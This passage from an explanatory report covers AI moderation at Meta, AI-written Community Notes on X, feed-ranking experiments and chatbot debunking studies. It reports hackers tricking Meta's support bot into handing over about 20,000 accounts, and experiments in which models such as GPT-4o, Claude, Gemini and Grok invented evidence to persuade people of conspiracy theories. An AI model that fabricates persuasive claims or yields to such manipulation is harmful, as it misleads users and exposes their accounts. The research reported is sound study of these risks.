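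The systems did badly, scoring between −0.10 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the community's majority view and 0 is chance. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two systems did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to their prompts. Results were worst for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, where nearly every system agreed with the community less often than chance would predict.

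Chance and Chang also added a sentence to the policy of one system, ShieldGemma, stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average probability of a violation that ShieldGemma assigned fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but it also fell by 0.06 for hateful ones. The system's F1 score for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, largely because it had previously been flagging too much. Chance and Chang conclude that the added sentence made the system more lenient but no better at distinguishing reclaimed posts from hateful ones.

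These were older models, and current ones probably do better. The community members also answered on the assumption that the author belonged to the group, which a platform often can't know. Even a better model can't determine this if the information isn't in the post. A platform could infer each user's race or sexuality, but it would then hold a database that most users would not want to exist.

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that a model rented from another company also receives that company's instructions, which take priority if they conflict with the platform's policy. The platform may think its rules are firm when the model is also following instructions the platform can't fully see. They also worry about communities that wrote their own rules. Volunteer moderators argue over hard cases, and those arguments are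 partly how a community works out what its rules mean. If a model decides the cases, the community may stop having the arguments and may start rewording its rules to suit the model.

Errors also differ between languages. According to EFF, documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen took from Meta showed that its algorithms for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. That figure describes an older generation of systems, but some of the causes remain. In Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, for example, labelled datasets contain mistakes partly because companies hired few annotators who speak the languages. Language models need fewer labels than the older classifiers did, but measuring how often they are wrong still requires accurate labels.

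### Meta's rollout in 2026

Meta has made the largest known shift to this kind of moderation. The US public radio station WYSU (2025) reported that by May 2025 Meta was using language models to clear posts it was "highly confident" broke no rules, so that human reviewers could focus on the rest. Meta said at the time that the models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas.

In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. These include people from companies such as Accenture who review posts by hand, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta reported that in early tests the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts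 a day that no team had caught. The new systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier ones covered about 80 languages.

In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta said that people would still write the policies, train and test the models, make the final decision when someone appeals against losing an account, and decide when to inform the police. It promised to switch to AI-first enforcement only where the technology had consistently beaten its existing systems in every test.

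In June the Financial Times reported that language models had taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle at Meta. Meta planned to raise this share to 90% or more for some kinds of content by the end of the year, according to Wallace's *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (2026). heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) adds that the models learned partly from past human decisions on appeals. The Financial Times' sources said the main purpose was to save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's investments in AI, but Meta denied this.

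Meta defends its moderation models by saying that, on average, they make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more real violations. Some employees were already unhappy in June. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, one insider said the models still removed or hid harmless posts and had too little oversight for such a fast rollout.

By November the complaints had grown. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that employees told the Guardian layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half or two-thirds. They said the AI tools handled nuance poorly, especially outside English, and left people with few ways to get a mistake corrected. In *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports one employee's account that even people who know someone at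 Meta now struggle to reach anybody who can help with a difficult case. Meta called claims of politically biased enforcement baseless and pointed out that users can appeal.

### Weighing Meta's figures against the insiders

Meta's figures and the employees' account can both be true. A 13% reduction means that for every 100 mistakes human reviewers made in the tests, the models made 87. Suppose 90 of those 100 human mistakes were in English. If the models made 20% fewer mistakes in English and 50% more in all other languages, they would make 72 mistakes in English and 15 elsewhere, for a total of 87. Moderation would improve on average but get much worse in most of the world's languages. Meta has not shown that this happened, but a 13% average reduction is consistent with it.

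Meta says it identifies the models' mistakes by comparing their decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. This is a reasonable standard, but it can't reveal errors that the models share with those reviewers, such as misreading a dialect that neither understands.

Meta also says in its integrity report that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content posted in a quarter. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because 0.1% of 100 billion posts is 100 million, and because most posts are things like holiday photos and birthday wishes that no system would remove. If a platform removed two posts in every thousand and one of the two was a mistake, its error rate by this measure would be 0.1%, even though half of its removals were wrong.

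The evidence from insiders has weaknesses too. They are anonymous, some may fear for their own jobs, and they see the cases that go wrong rather than a representative sample. The group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the earlier rate. Some of the increase may come from more people reporting takedowns to the group, and the count doesn't show whether AI made the decisions.

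The two best-known failures of autumn 2026 are also weaker evidence about language models than they seem, because neither came from a model misreading a speech policy. On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Meta eventually explained that its network security systems had detected a Claude tool reading profiles in rapid bursts and had wrongly taken down the account. In Brazil, President Lula's campaign complained that Meta's automatic translation had, among other errors, turned "Flávio, future prisoner" into "Flávio future president".

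These cases do show how much depends on fast correction. A 90-minute suspension would hardly matter on most days, but No Kings lost its account when it most needed it. In Brazil, Meta told the electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours, but few ordinary users can get such a fast review through a court.

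Meta's models probably make fewer mistakes than its human reviewers on the average post in its tests. The employees' complaints are mostly about unusual posts, other languages and the difficulty of getting errors fixed, and Meta's averages don't cover these problems. Outsiders would learn much more from error rates for each language and the share of appeals that succeed. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found in October that platforms had disclosed little about how such systems work or are tested. It called relying mainly on these systems during an election "an untested proposition".

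### What platforms and reviewers gain

There is still a strong case for using these models. EFF, which is critical of automated moderation, says the main benefit is sparing human reviewers, who look at horrific material for little pay and often suffer lasting psychological harm. Some of that harm shifts to the people who have to look at such material to train the models. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) notes that many of the workers who helped train the models now seem likely to lose their jobs to them.

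Models can also be more consistent than human reviewers. Two tired reviewers in different offices may treat the same post differently, but a platform can run one model over every post with the same policy and threshold. It can also use a model to test a draft rule before publishing it. Chakrabarti and colleagues had a language model reword each of their policies, then looked for posts that got different labels under the two wordings. They used those posts to find ambiguous phrases and rewrote the policy until both wordings almost always produced the same labels.

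Speed matters most when a harmful post is spreading. If a false voting date appears on the morning of an election, a platform that has to brief thousands of reviewers will be too late, while one that only has to edit a policy might remove most copies by noon.

### Errors and rule changes at scale

Even a system with an error rate of 0.5% will make five million mistakes in a billion decisions. Cutting the error rate by 13% still leaves 4.35 million. And because each decision costs little, a platform is likely to make more of them. If it doubled the number of decisions after switching to the better model, it would make 8.7 million mistakes, far more than before the switch.

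A single model can also concentrate mistakes on one community. Suppose 1,000 people each post a harmless slang phrase that 5% of human reviewers misread as a threat. If the platform assigns reviewers at random, they will remove about 50 of the posts. A single model that misreads the phrase may remove all 1,000. The average error rate across the platform might be no higher, but one community can no longer use its own slang, and other communities don't notice.

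Appeals work less well for the same reason. As with detectors, a second check helps only if it makes different mistakes, and a model that reviews an appeal using the same policy and information will probably repeat its first answer. EFF wants people to decide all appeals, but Meta promises a human decision only for appeals over disabled accounts, which leaves out the much larger number of people who lose a single post. Automated support is also a security risk. In 2026, hackers tricked Meta's AI support bot into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026).

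One advantage of a shared error is that engineers can fix it everywhere at once, but they first have to find it. Disagreements between human reviewers used to provide a clue that something was wrong with a rule, and one model applying one policy produces far fewer of them. Running several different models would bring some of them back. Chance and Chang found that the systems they tested differed so much that whether a reclaimed slur stays up can depend on which company's model a platform uses. That is unfair to users, but a platform that ran several models could use their disagreements to see which posts deserve a closer look.

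Changing the model can also change the rules in effect. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation, and in 2026 it told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Two models given the same policy can produce different decisions about borderline posts, so a switch like this may change what billions of users are allowed to post without anyone editing the policy.

When people enforced a platform's speech rules, changing a rule required their cooperation. Managers had to write guidance, explain it to thousands of reviewers and answer their questions. With a language model, a handful of employees can change the rules in an afternoon, and a government that wanted a rule changed would need fewer people to cooperate.

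Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that platforms mostly forbid frontline human reviewers to use their own judgement, so few of them could have refused to apply a bad rule. But they did know what the rule was, and much of what outsiders know about Meta's errors comes from people inside the company. Haugen's documents revealed the wrongful deletion of Arabic posts. In internal messages obtained by the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo, Meta staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts had faced more restrictions than his opponent's. As moderation teams shrink, fewer people will be able to notice such errors and tell anyone about them.

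## Ranking posts and attaching corrections

A platform can shape what people believe without removing anything. Suppose the accounts a user follows publish 1,000 posts a day and the user reads 50 of them. Whoever ranks the posts decides which 950 the user misses. If one of the 50 is a false story with a correction beneath it, whoever chose the correction has some influence too.

People are less likely to notice a change in ranking than a removal. Platforms usually notify authors when they remove a post and let them appeal, but they normally don't tell an author whose post drops from tenth place to four-hundredth, and readers don't know what they would otherwise have seen. Corrections are more open because everyone can read them, and X (formerly Twitter) publishes the method it uses to choose them.

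### How Community Notes chooses a correction

Community Notes is X's programme for adding context to misleading posts. Volunteers propose short notes with sources, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X then gives each note a bridging score, which is high only when raters who usually disagree with each other find the note helpful. A simple majority vote would let whichever side had more raters decide what counts as misleading.

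The explainer *Community Notes by X* describes how the algorithm treats each rating as the sum of four terms:

*predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)*

- The overall mean is a baseline shared by every rating.
- The rater's leniency is how generous this person tends to be compared with other raters.
- The note's helpfulness is the approval that the other terms can't explain. This is the bridging score.
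- The two viewpoints are positive or negative numbers. If they have the same sign, the model expects a higher rating, because people tend to like notes that suit their side.

The algorithm isn't given any labels for which raters are on the left or right. It searches for the set of numbers that best reproduces all the ratings, so raters who often agree get similar viewpoint numbers. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that in practice a rater's number corresponds closely to their politics, with negative values for the left and positive values for the right.

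According to X's guide to the algorithm, the normal threshold for displaying a note is a helpfulness of 0.40. Suppose the overall mean is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient, and each has a viewpoint of −1 (left) or +1 (right). Ten people rate each of two notes.

| | Left-leaning raters | Right-leaning raters | Average rating | Helpfulness | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 2 raters, average 0 | 8 raters, average 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | No |
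| Cross-party note | 5 raters, average 0.8 | 5 raters, average 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.45 | Yes |

For the partisan note, 0.3 + helpfulness + viewpoint must equal 1 on the right, and 0.3 + helpfulness − viewpoint must equal 0 on the left, so helpfulness is 0.20 and viewpoint is 0.5. The note fails even though 80% of its raters liked it, because the model attributes most of that approval to politics. The other note has a lower average rating but passes because both sides mostly approve of it.

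The real algorithm is stricter with notes that have few ratings. It pulls every note's helpfulness score towards zero, and only a good number of ratings can outweigh that pull. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs the programme, puts the effective minimum at about ten ratings. A separate filter, described in the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, holds back notes whose early ratings split sharply by viewpoint, even if most of those ratings are positive.

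X assumes that a correction is probably right if political opponents both find it helpful. The formula doesn't measure whether a note is true, but the notes that get through do seem to be accurate. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) cites a study in which medical professionals checked 205 notes related to COVID-19 and found 98% accurate. Many notes rely on professional fact-checkers, Wikipedia or news reports, so the users who rate them are partly choosing among other people's research.

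### What notes achieve and when they fail to appear

Notes reduce the spread of the posts they are attached to. Miller and colleagues cite one study that found a 46% drop in reposts after a note appeared, and another that found authors were much more likely to delete their misleading posts. The main limit is delay. In R Street's data, the median time to accept or reject a note was about six hours, and a tenth of decisions took nearly two days. If a false post would get 1,000 reposts without a note, and 800 come before the note appears, a 46% drop in the remaining 200 prevents 92, or about 9% of the total.

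Most proposed notes never appear. DiResta and two journalists report in *Briefing* (2026) that 88% of all notes are stuck waiting for more ratings, a share that has barely changed in three years. Some are on posts that few people see, and others have plenty of ratings but can't win support from both sides.

The second problem is worst in elections. An October 2026 study found that the programme had failed to flag the vast majority of false claims about the US midterms, including some promoted by X's owner, Elon Musk, according to eNCA's *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

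Renée DiResta, who has studied rumours over several election cycles, built an AI note writer to help with the midterms. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes an earlier rumour that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The rumour began when an influencer posted screenshots of the Associated Press website as it updated the vote totals. The Associated Press, the governor of California and law enforcement officials disputed the claim, and fact-checkers quickly wrote about it. People and AI systems both proposed notes, but none passed the rating process.

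Influence operations often push stories that one side already wants to believe. If an operation persuades most of one party to accept a false claim, a correction is also less likely to appear, because raters from that party will mark it unhelpful. X could lower the threshold for showing notes, but then more partisan notes would appear too.

DiResta also found that the bot often couldn't get the facts, because state and local government websites frequently block automated visitors. It had to wait for a journalist to repeat what an official had already published. A new rumour is also sometimes true, and an AI can't tell whether it is until somebody who knows what happened has explained it.

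### AI takes over the writing

In July 2025 X opened Community Notes to AI note writers. The company promised that humans would be "still in charge" because AI notes would need the same cross-party ratings as other notes, according to MediaPost's *AI Chatbots To Begin Writing 'Community Notes' On X*. X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September.

AI writers' share of the notes displayed on X grew faster than forecast. In early February 2026 they were writing about 23% of these notes, and Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, forecast that they would reach 50% by December. Indicator, which published the forecast, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May. It described the people in control as a small group of hobbyists and researchers.

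X itself was running most of the successful bots. Miller and colleagues found that the Community Writer, a system built by X's team, produced 52% of displayed notes in June 2026. DiResta reports that by September the system's six accounts were writing 55% of displayed notes and more than 90% of all notes that AI writers proposed.

The Community Writer works as follows.

1. It receives posts that users have questioned, either by requesting a note or by asking X's chatbot, Grok, something like "is this true?" The broadest feed contained about 24,000 posts a day in June.
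2. A model predicts which posts could end up with a displayed note. On the broadest feed it drops about 83% of them.
3. Two versions of Grok research each remaining post and write drafts, or decline if the post needs no correction or they can't find good sources.
4. Other models reject drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve, that repeat recent mistakes, or whose sources don't match the image or video in the post.
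5. Volunteers rate the notes that survive. The system checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that look likely to fail.

In June the system drafted about 240,000 notes, submitted about 40,000 and got about 3,600 displayed. Almost every step relies on predicting what raters will approve, which creates an incentive to write whatever pleases them.

X's team has a good case that this helps users. The number of notes displayed each day has risen by 86% since AI writers arrived. When the Community Writer and somebody else both proposed a note, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. It also uses volunteers' time well, since it produces 52% of displayed notes with only 22% of the ratings.

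Miller and colleagues also argue that X's bots have no special privileges. The Community Writer uses the same public interface and is subject to the same quota rules as other AI writers, and its code is open source. The quota depends on a writer's hit rate, which is the number of its notes displayed minus the number rejected, divided by all its eligible notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

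DiResta replies that equal rules still favour the company with more money and better access. Outsiders must pay to use Grok or search X for evidence, and X doesn't. Few unpaid volunteers could afford to draft 240,000 notes in a month. X's bots owe their share of displayed notes largely to volume. About 9% of their notes succeed once deleted notes are included, a rate similar to that of other leading AI writers and lower than that of some of the most prolific humans.

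Human raters can still block notes. Reporters at the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) found that raters had kept AI notes from appearing that seemed to have been written without the knowledge that Donald Trump was serving a second term. But raters can't approve a note that nobody has written, or restore a fact that the writer left out. Among posts with a displayed note in June, 42% had no note proposed by a person. Miller and colleagues think this is because people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. It could also mean that fewer people write notes when a bot has usually written one already, although R Street found that the number of human notes stayed fairly stable up to March.

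X now runs the programme, writes most of the notes that users see, and trains the model that writes them. Grok's answers on political subjects have changed after staff edited its instructions. If the bots were biased in selecting false claims to correct, raters would find it hard to notice, because each note could be accurate and fair. But X publishes the notes and ratings, so outsiders can look for such a bias across thousands of notes, which few other platforms make possible.

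### Whether AI notes are better

Li and Bakker did the most careful test so far. From November 2025 to January 2026 they ran their own AI note writer on X, which used Grok to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini to write. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. They compared these notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

| Raters | Average share rating AI notes helpful | Average share rating human notes helpful |
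|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

All three groups preferred the AI notes on average, but the advantage was about half as large among right-leaning raters. It was also smaller among more extreme raters. The researchers counted anyone with a viewpoint above +0.15 as right-leaning, and their fitted equation predicts that the advantage falls to zero at about +0.55 and that raters further right would prefer human notes.

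One possible reason is the choice of sources. The AI writer cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% of notes written by people, and also cited the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes more often. People cited other posts on X far more often. Raters who distrust the established media may score a note lower for linking to it, though the study did not test this.

The preference for AI notes was also fairly mild. People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them equal ratings 71% of the time. When the ratings differed, they rated the AI note higher 54.4% of the time. The AI notes' advantage was largest on posts about health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful, and almost disappeared on posts about AI-generated content.

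R Street, a think tank, studied nearly 424,000 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. It found 24 active AI accounts, which had written 7.4% of the notes. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes but 8.9% of the human ones. In Li and Bakker's data, by contrast, X displayed the human notes more often.

| Comparison | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| R Street, all posts | 18.0% | 8.9% |
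| Li and Bakker, same set of posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Li and Bakker, notes with at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |

The results differ because R Street's comparison favours the AI writers, while Li and Bakker's favours the people. People can write notes on any post, but a note on a post that few users see may never get ten ratings. AI writers can only work on posts that users have already questioned, which tend to be popular, and X's quota restricts the weaker bots. The human success rate is about twice as high in Li and Bakker's data as in R Street's, which suggests that the choice of post matters a great deal.

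In Li and Bakker's study, the AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so where both people and the AI wrote notes, 66% of the human notes came first. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings and AI notes 22, and the algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. People had also written no notes on about half the posts, probably including many that were less visible. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, human and AI notes did about equally well.

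R Street tried to correct for missing ratings by counting only notes that were accepted or rejected. On this measure, AI notes succeeded 88.8% of the time and human notes 68.5%. But this still compares notes on different posts, and it leaves out every note that the polarisation filter blocked. Li and Bakker's comparison is better evidence about quality. When they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18, a real advantage but a much smaller one than R Street's headline figures suggest.

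Both studies predate most of the Community Writer's dominance, and neither shows that AI notes are more accurate, because raters judge helpfulness rather than accuracy. R Street did find a consistent weakness in the AI notes. When raters marked one unhelpful, about half said the post needed no note. Some of these notes fact-checked jokes. An AI writer can submit a note only if it classifies the post as misleading, and a model checking for false claims will sometimes flag posts that make no serious claim.

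### Ranking the whole feed

Ranking affects everything in a user's feed, but notes affect only a small part of what people read. Posts in even the broadest feed available to AI note writers made up only about 8% of views on X, and few of those posts received a note.

Large platforms mostly rank posts by predicted engagement. A model estimates the chance that a user will like a post, reply to it or react in other ways, then multiplies each chance by a weight and adds up the results. In the code Twitter published in 2023, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5, and negative feedback such as clicking "not interested" −74. According to an analysis published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the large weight on negative feedback was welcome because it let users improve their feeds, but platforms change these numbers often.

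Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a photo of a friend's garden and a 0.2% chance of replying. The photo scores 0.05 + 0.027, or about 0.08. An insulting political post might have a 2% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of negative feedback. It scores 0.01 + 0.27 − 0.074, or about 0.21, so it ranks above the photo even if no one at the company wants angrier politics.

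X has since moved to a system based on Grok's architecture. The code it released in January 2026 replaces most hand-written rules with a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. The model can predict engagement from each user's history of likes, replies and other actions, without analyzing what a post means. Musk had gone further in October 2025, announcing that Grok would read all of the more than 100 million posts made each day and match them with users. Meta's Threads offers a more limited option, adjusting users' feeds for a few days when they write a request for more or less of a topic.

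A language model can rank posts by anything a person can describe. Policy-as-prompt brought the same change to moderation. A platform could ask for posts that explain an opponent's view fairly, or for posts that make the government look good, and switch between the two by editing a sentence. In June 2025, X began testing bridging as a ranking signal by highlighting posts liked by people who normally disagree, according to CJR's *Get Noted* (2025). There is little public evidence of how the experiment affected users' opinions.

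### What re-ranking does to attitudes

The clearest experiment with a language model is *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, which Piccardi and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025. They recruited 1,256 people who used X during the 2024 US presidential campaign and had them install a browser extension. As each person's feed loaded, a language model flagged posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. The extension moved those posts down for some people and up for others.

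Over ten days, people who saw fewer hostile posts became warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more became colder. Both shifts were a little more than 2 points on a 100-point scale, with no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans. The researchers compare this to about three years of change in these feelings in the United States. But the shift is small for any one person, and the experiment can't show whether it would fade after a month or keep growing.

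Larger experiments on Meta's platforms found no such effect. Guess and colleagues (2023) gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their polarisation and political knowledge did not measurably change. Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut content from like-minded sources by about a third in the feeds of around 23,000 Facebook users, and also found no measurable effect on attitudes. Critics later pointed out that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the election, so the ordinary feed used for comparison in the first study was probably less harmful than usual.

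A later experiment on X may help to explain the difference. In 2023, Gauthier and colleagues assigned active US users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks (*Nature*, 2026). People who switched to the algorithm moved towards more conservative positions on some questions, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, but those who switched away from it did not move back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after they stopped using it. Party loyalty and feelings towards the other party did not change significantly in either direction.

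If this is right, the Meta studies could have missed an effect that had already happened, because turning off an algorithm doesn't undo what people have learned or whom they have chosen to follow. It would also mean that a biased ranking system could keep affecting users after someone had fixed it. But this is one experiment on one platform, and its results may depend on which content X's algorithm favoured in 2023.

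These experiments suggest that ranking can move some political attitudes by small amounts within weeks. They are weak evidence about the effects of years of exposure, and none of them tested a system that had learned to change beliefs. Piccardi and colleagues moved one kind of post up or down by a fixed rule. A platform could try thousands of rankings, see how each one changed what people later wrote and shared, and keep the ones that had the effect it wanted. It can also run many tests at once on users who don't know they are taking part, whereas outside researchers needed volunteers and a browser extension to run a single test on 1,256 people.

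## Changing minds through conversation

In a conversation, a language model can respond to one person's particular reasons for believing something, whereas a correction under a post has to suit everyone who reads it. Conversation is the most direct form of counter-persuasion, and in experiments it has shifted beliefs that many psychologists thought evidence could hardly change.

### How a debunking dialogue works

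The best-known example is DebunkBot. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested the method behind it on 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory.

1. The person describes the theory and their evidence for it in their own words.
2. A model condenses this into one statement. The person rates their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).
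3. GPT-4 Turbo receives the person's reasons and rating, with an instruction to persuade them that the theory is wrong. They exchange three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes on average.
4. The person rates the same statement again.

If someone thinks the moon landings were faked because the flag seems to wave, the model can explain that the flag had a rod along its top edge. If someone brings up radiation instead, the model can address that.

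For comparison, other believers chatted with the model about a neutral topic. In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the comparison group, and in the second by 12.3 points more. That is a drop of about 20%, so someone who began 80% sure would end up about 64% sure on average. In the first experiment, 27% of the people who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the comparison group. Most of those who discussed their theory still leaned towards believing it, but their belief had not measurably recovered when the researchers contacted them after ten days and again after two months. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, for people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

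The method also works on some beliefs that influence operations exploit. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. The dialogues reduced belief more than a plain statement that the claim was wrong. Belief fell most among the strongest believers, though they also had the most room to change. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* describes a lasting reduction in those beliefs and warmer feelings towards Jews. ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism, supported the study.

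### Why it works

The original result had several possible explanations. People might defer to a machine they consider neutral, enjoy having a patient listener, or give in to the sheer amount of text. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested these explanations on 2,193 people by changing one part of the procedure at a time.

| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief (points) |
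|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| AI informs and does not try to persuade | 11.6 |
| AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Researchers present the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI must persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Removing the facts and arguments was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the model's replies still included the claim that the theory was false, but they relied on stories, analogies and appeals to sympathy, such as requests to think about the victims of 9/11.

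A second experiment used GPT-5.2 and compared the full dialogue with a single message tailored to the person's reasons. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the dialogue, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 after an unrelated chat. Adjusted for differences in starting belief, the single message's effect was about 79% of the dialogue's. A bot that posts one tailored reply might therefore achieve much of what a conversation does.

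The experiments don't show that tone and rapport are irrelevant. In the first, the researchers could reliably detect a difference only if it was at least half the size of the original effect. Banning facts also removed sources, specific details and logical argument, so it isn't clear which of these matters most.

Deference to machines explains little of the effect. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but those with low trust still moved by about 11 points. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes another experiment in which the dialogues worked just as well when people thought they were talking to a person. Costello and colleagues suggest that people might do as well as the AI if they could supply the same evidence. But no one person knows the details of the Apollo programme, vaccine trials and the Kennedy assassination well enough to answer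 whatever a believer brings up.

### Debunking a story that is still unfolding

Influence operations often exploit breaking news, when a model has little evidence to use. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested dialogues within days of two attacks in the United States: the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

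People's belief in their own theory fell about 7 points more than in a comparison group that debated whether cats or dogs make better companions. The dialogue also did better than a list of 15 checked facts. After the attempt on Trump, when investigators knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives, the model relied less on evidence and more often asked questions, recommended credible sources and pointed out how much was still unknown.

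This is useful against a rumour, but it also shows how a defence can take a side too early. The conversations about the attempt on Trump reduced people's belief in "hidden or undisclosed factors" behind it by 7.6 points, but it was not obviously wrong to suspect such factors while the motive was unknown. Gemini 2.5 Pro made a worse mistake in 34 conversations after Kirk's death, when it told people that nobody had murdered him, presumably because its training ended before he died.

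The effect may have carried over to later events, but the evidence is mixed. People who had discussed the first assassination attempt on Trump with the model were less likely, two months later, to suspect a cover-up of the second. The Kirk dialogues had no significant effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories fell by 3.3 points, but the drop was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up. Even a reliable carry-over might not be entirely good, because if a conversation makes people less suspicious in general, they may also become slower to believe in a real conspiracy.

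### The same models can promote conspiracies

If facts are mainly what changes people's minds, true beliefs might have an advantage, because more evidence supports them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having models argue both for and against conspiracy theories.

The first three experiments involved 2,724 Americans. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a version of GPT-4o that argued for or against it. The researchers let the model lie in the first two experiments and told it to use only accurate claims in the third. A fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, used newer models that were again allowed to invent evidence. The researchers used an automated fact-checker to estimate how many of the models' claims were false.

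| Model | Change in belief when arguing against | Change in belief when arguing for | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | −12.9 | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | −11.0 | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 | 82.1% |

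When the models could lie, truth had no consistent advantage in changing average belief. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made little difference, since standard GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories in 97% of the conversations where the researchers asked it to.

People also liked the misleading AI better. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger and said it gave them more new information. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but slightly more after the model had argued for the conspiracy. This may be because people had chosen theories they half believed, so the misleading AI seemed to agree with them. An operator therefore can't rely on user satisfaction to reveal that a chatbot is misleading people.

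Few people can check a claim mid-conversation. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes Penn State research in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Tools for checking its claims made them more sceptical.

Truth did have some advantages in the conspiracy experiments:

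- In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.
- People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, the share willing to share a post supporting the theory fell by about 24 percentage points after the models argued against it. It rose by at most 9 points after any of them argued for it. These were mock posts, so nobody actually published one.
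- Corrections worked. In the first experiment, the researchers told the people they had misled what had happened, and a second conversation rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended nearly 6 points below where it had started.

In one extreme case, a participant who was 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour became 99% sure within a few minutes, after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. The participant's certainty fell to 10% after the correction.

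A correction that followed an argument against a conspiracy left the effect of that argument in place, so the corrections didn't succeed simply because they came last. But the researchers knew exactly whom they had misled and corrected them immediately, which a government that used a chatbot to spread a false story would have no reason to do.

### The accuracy instruction and who can remove it

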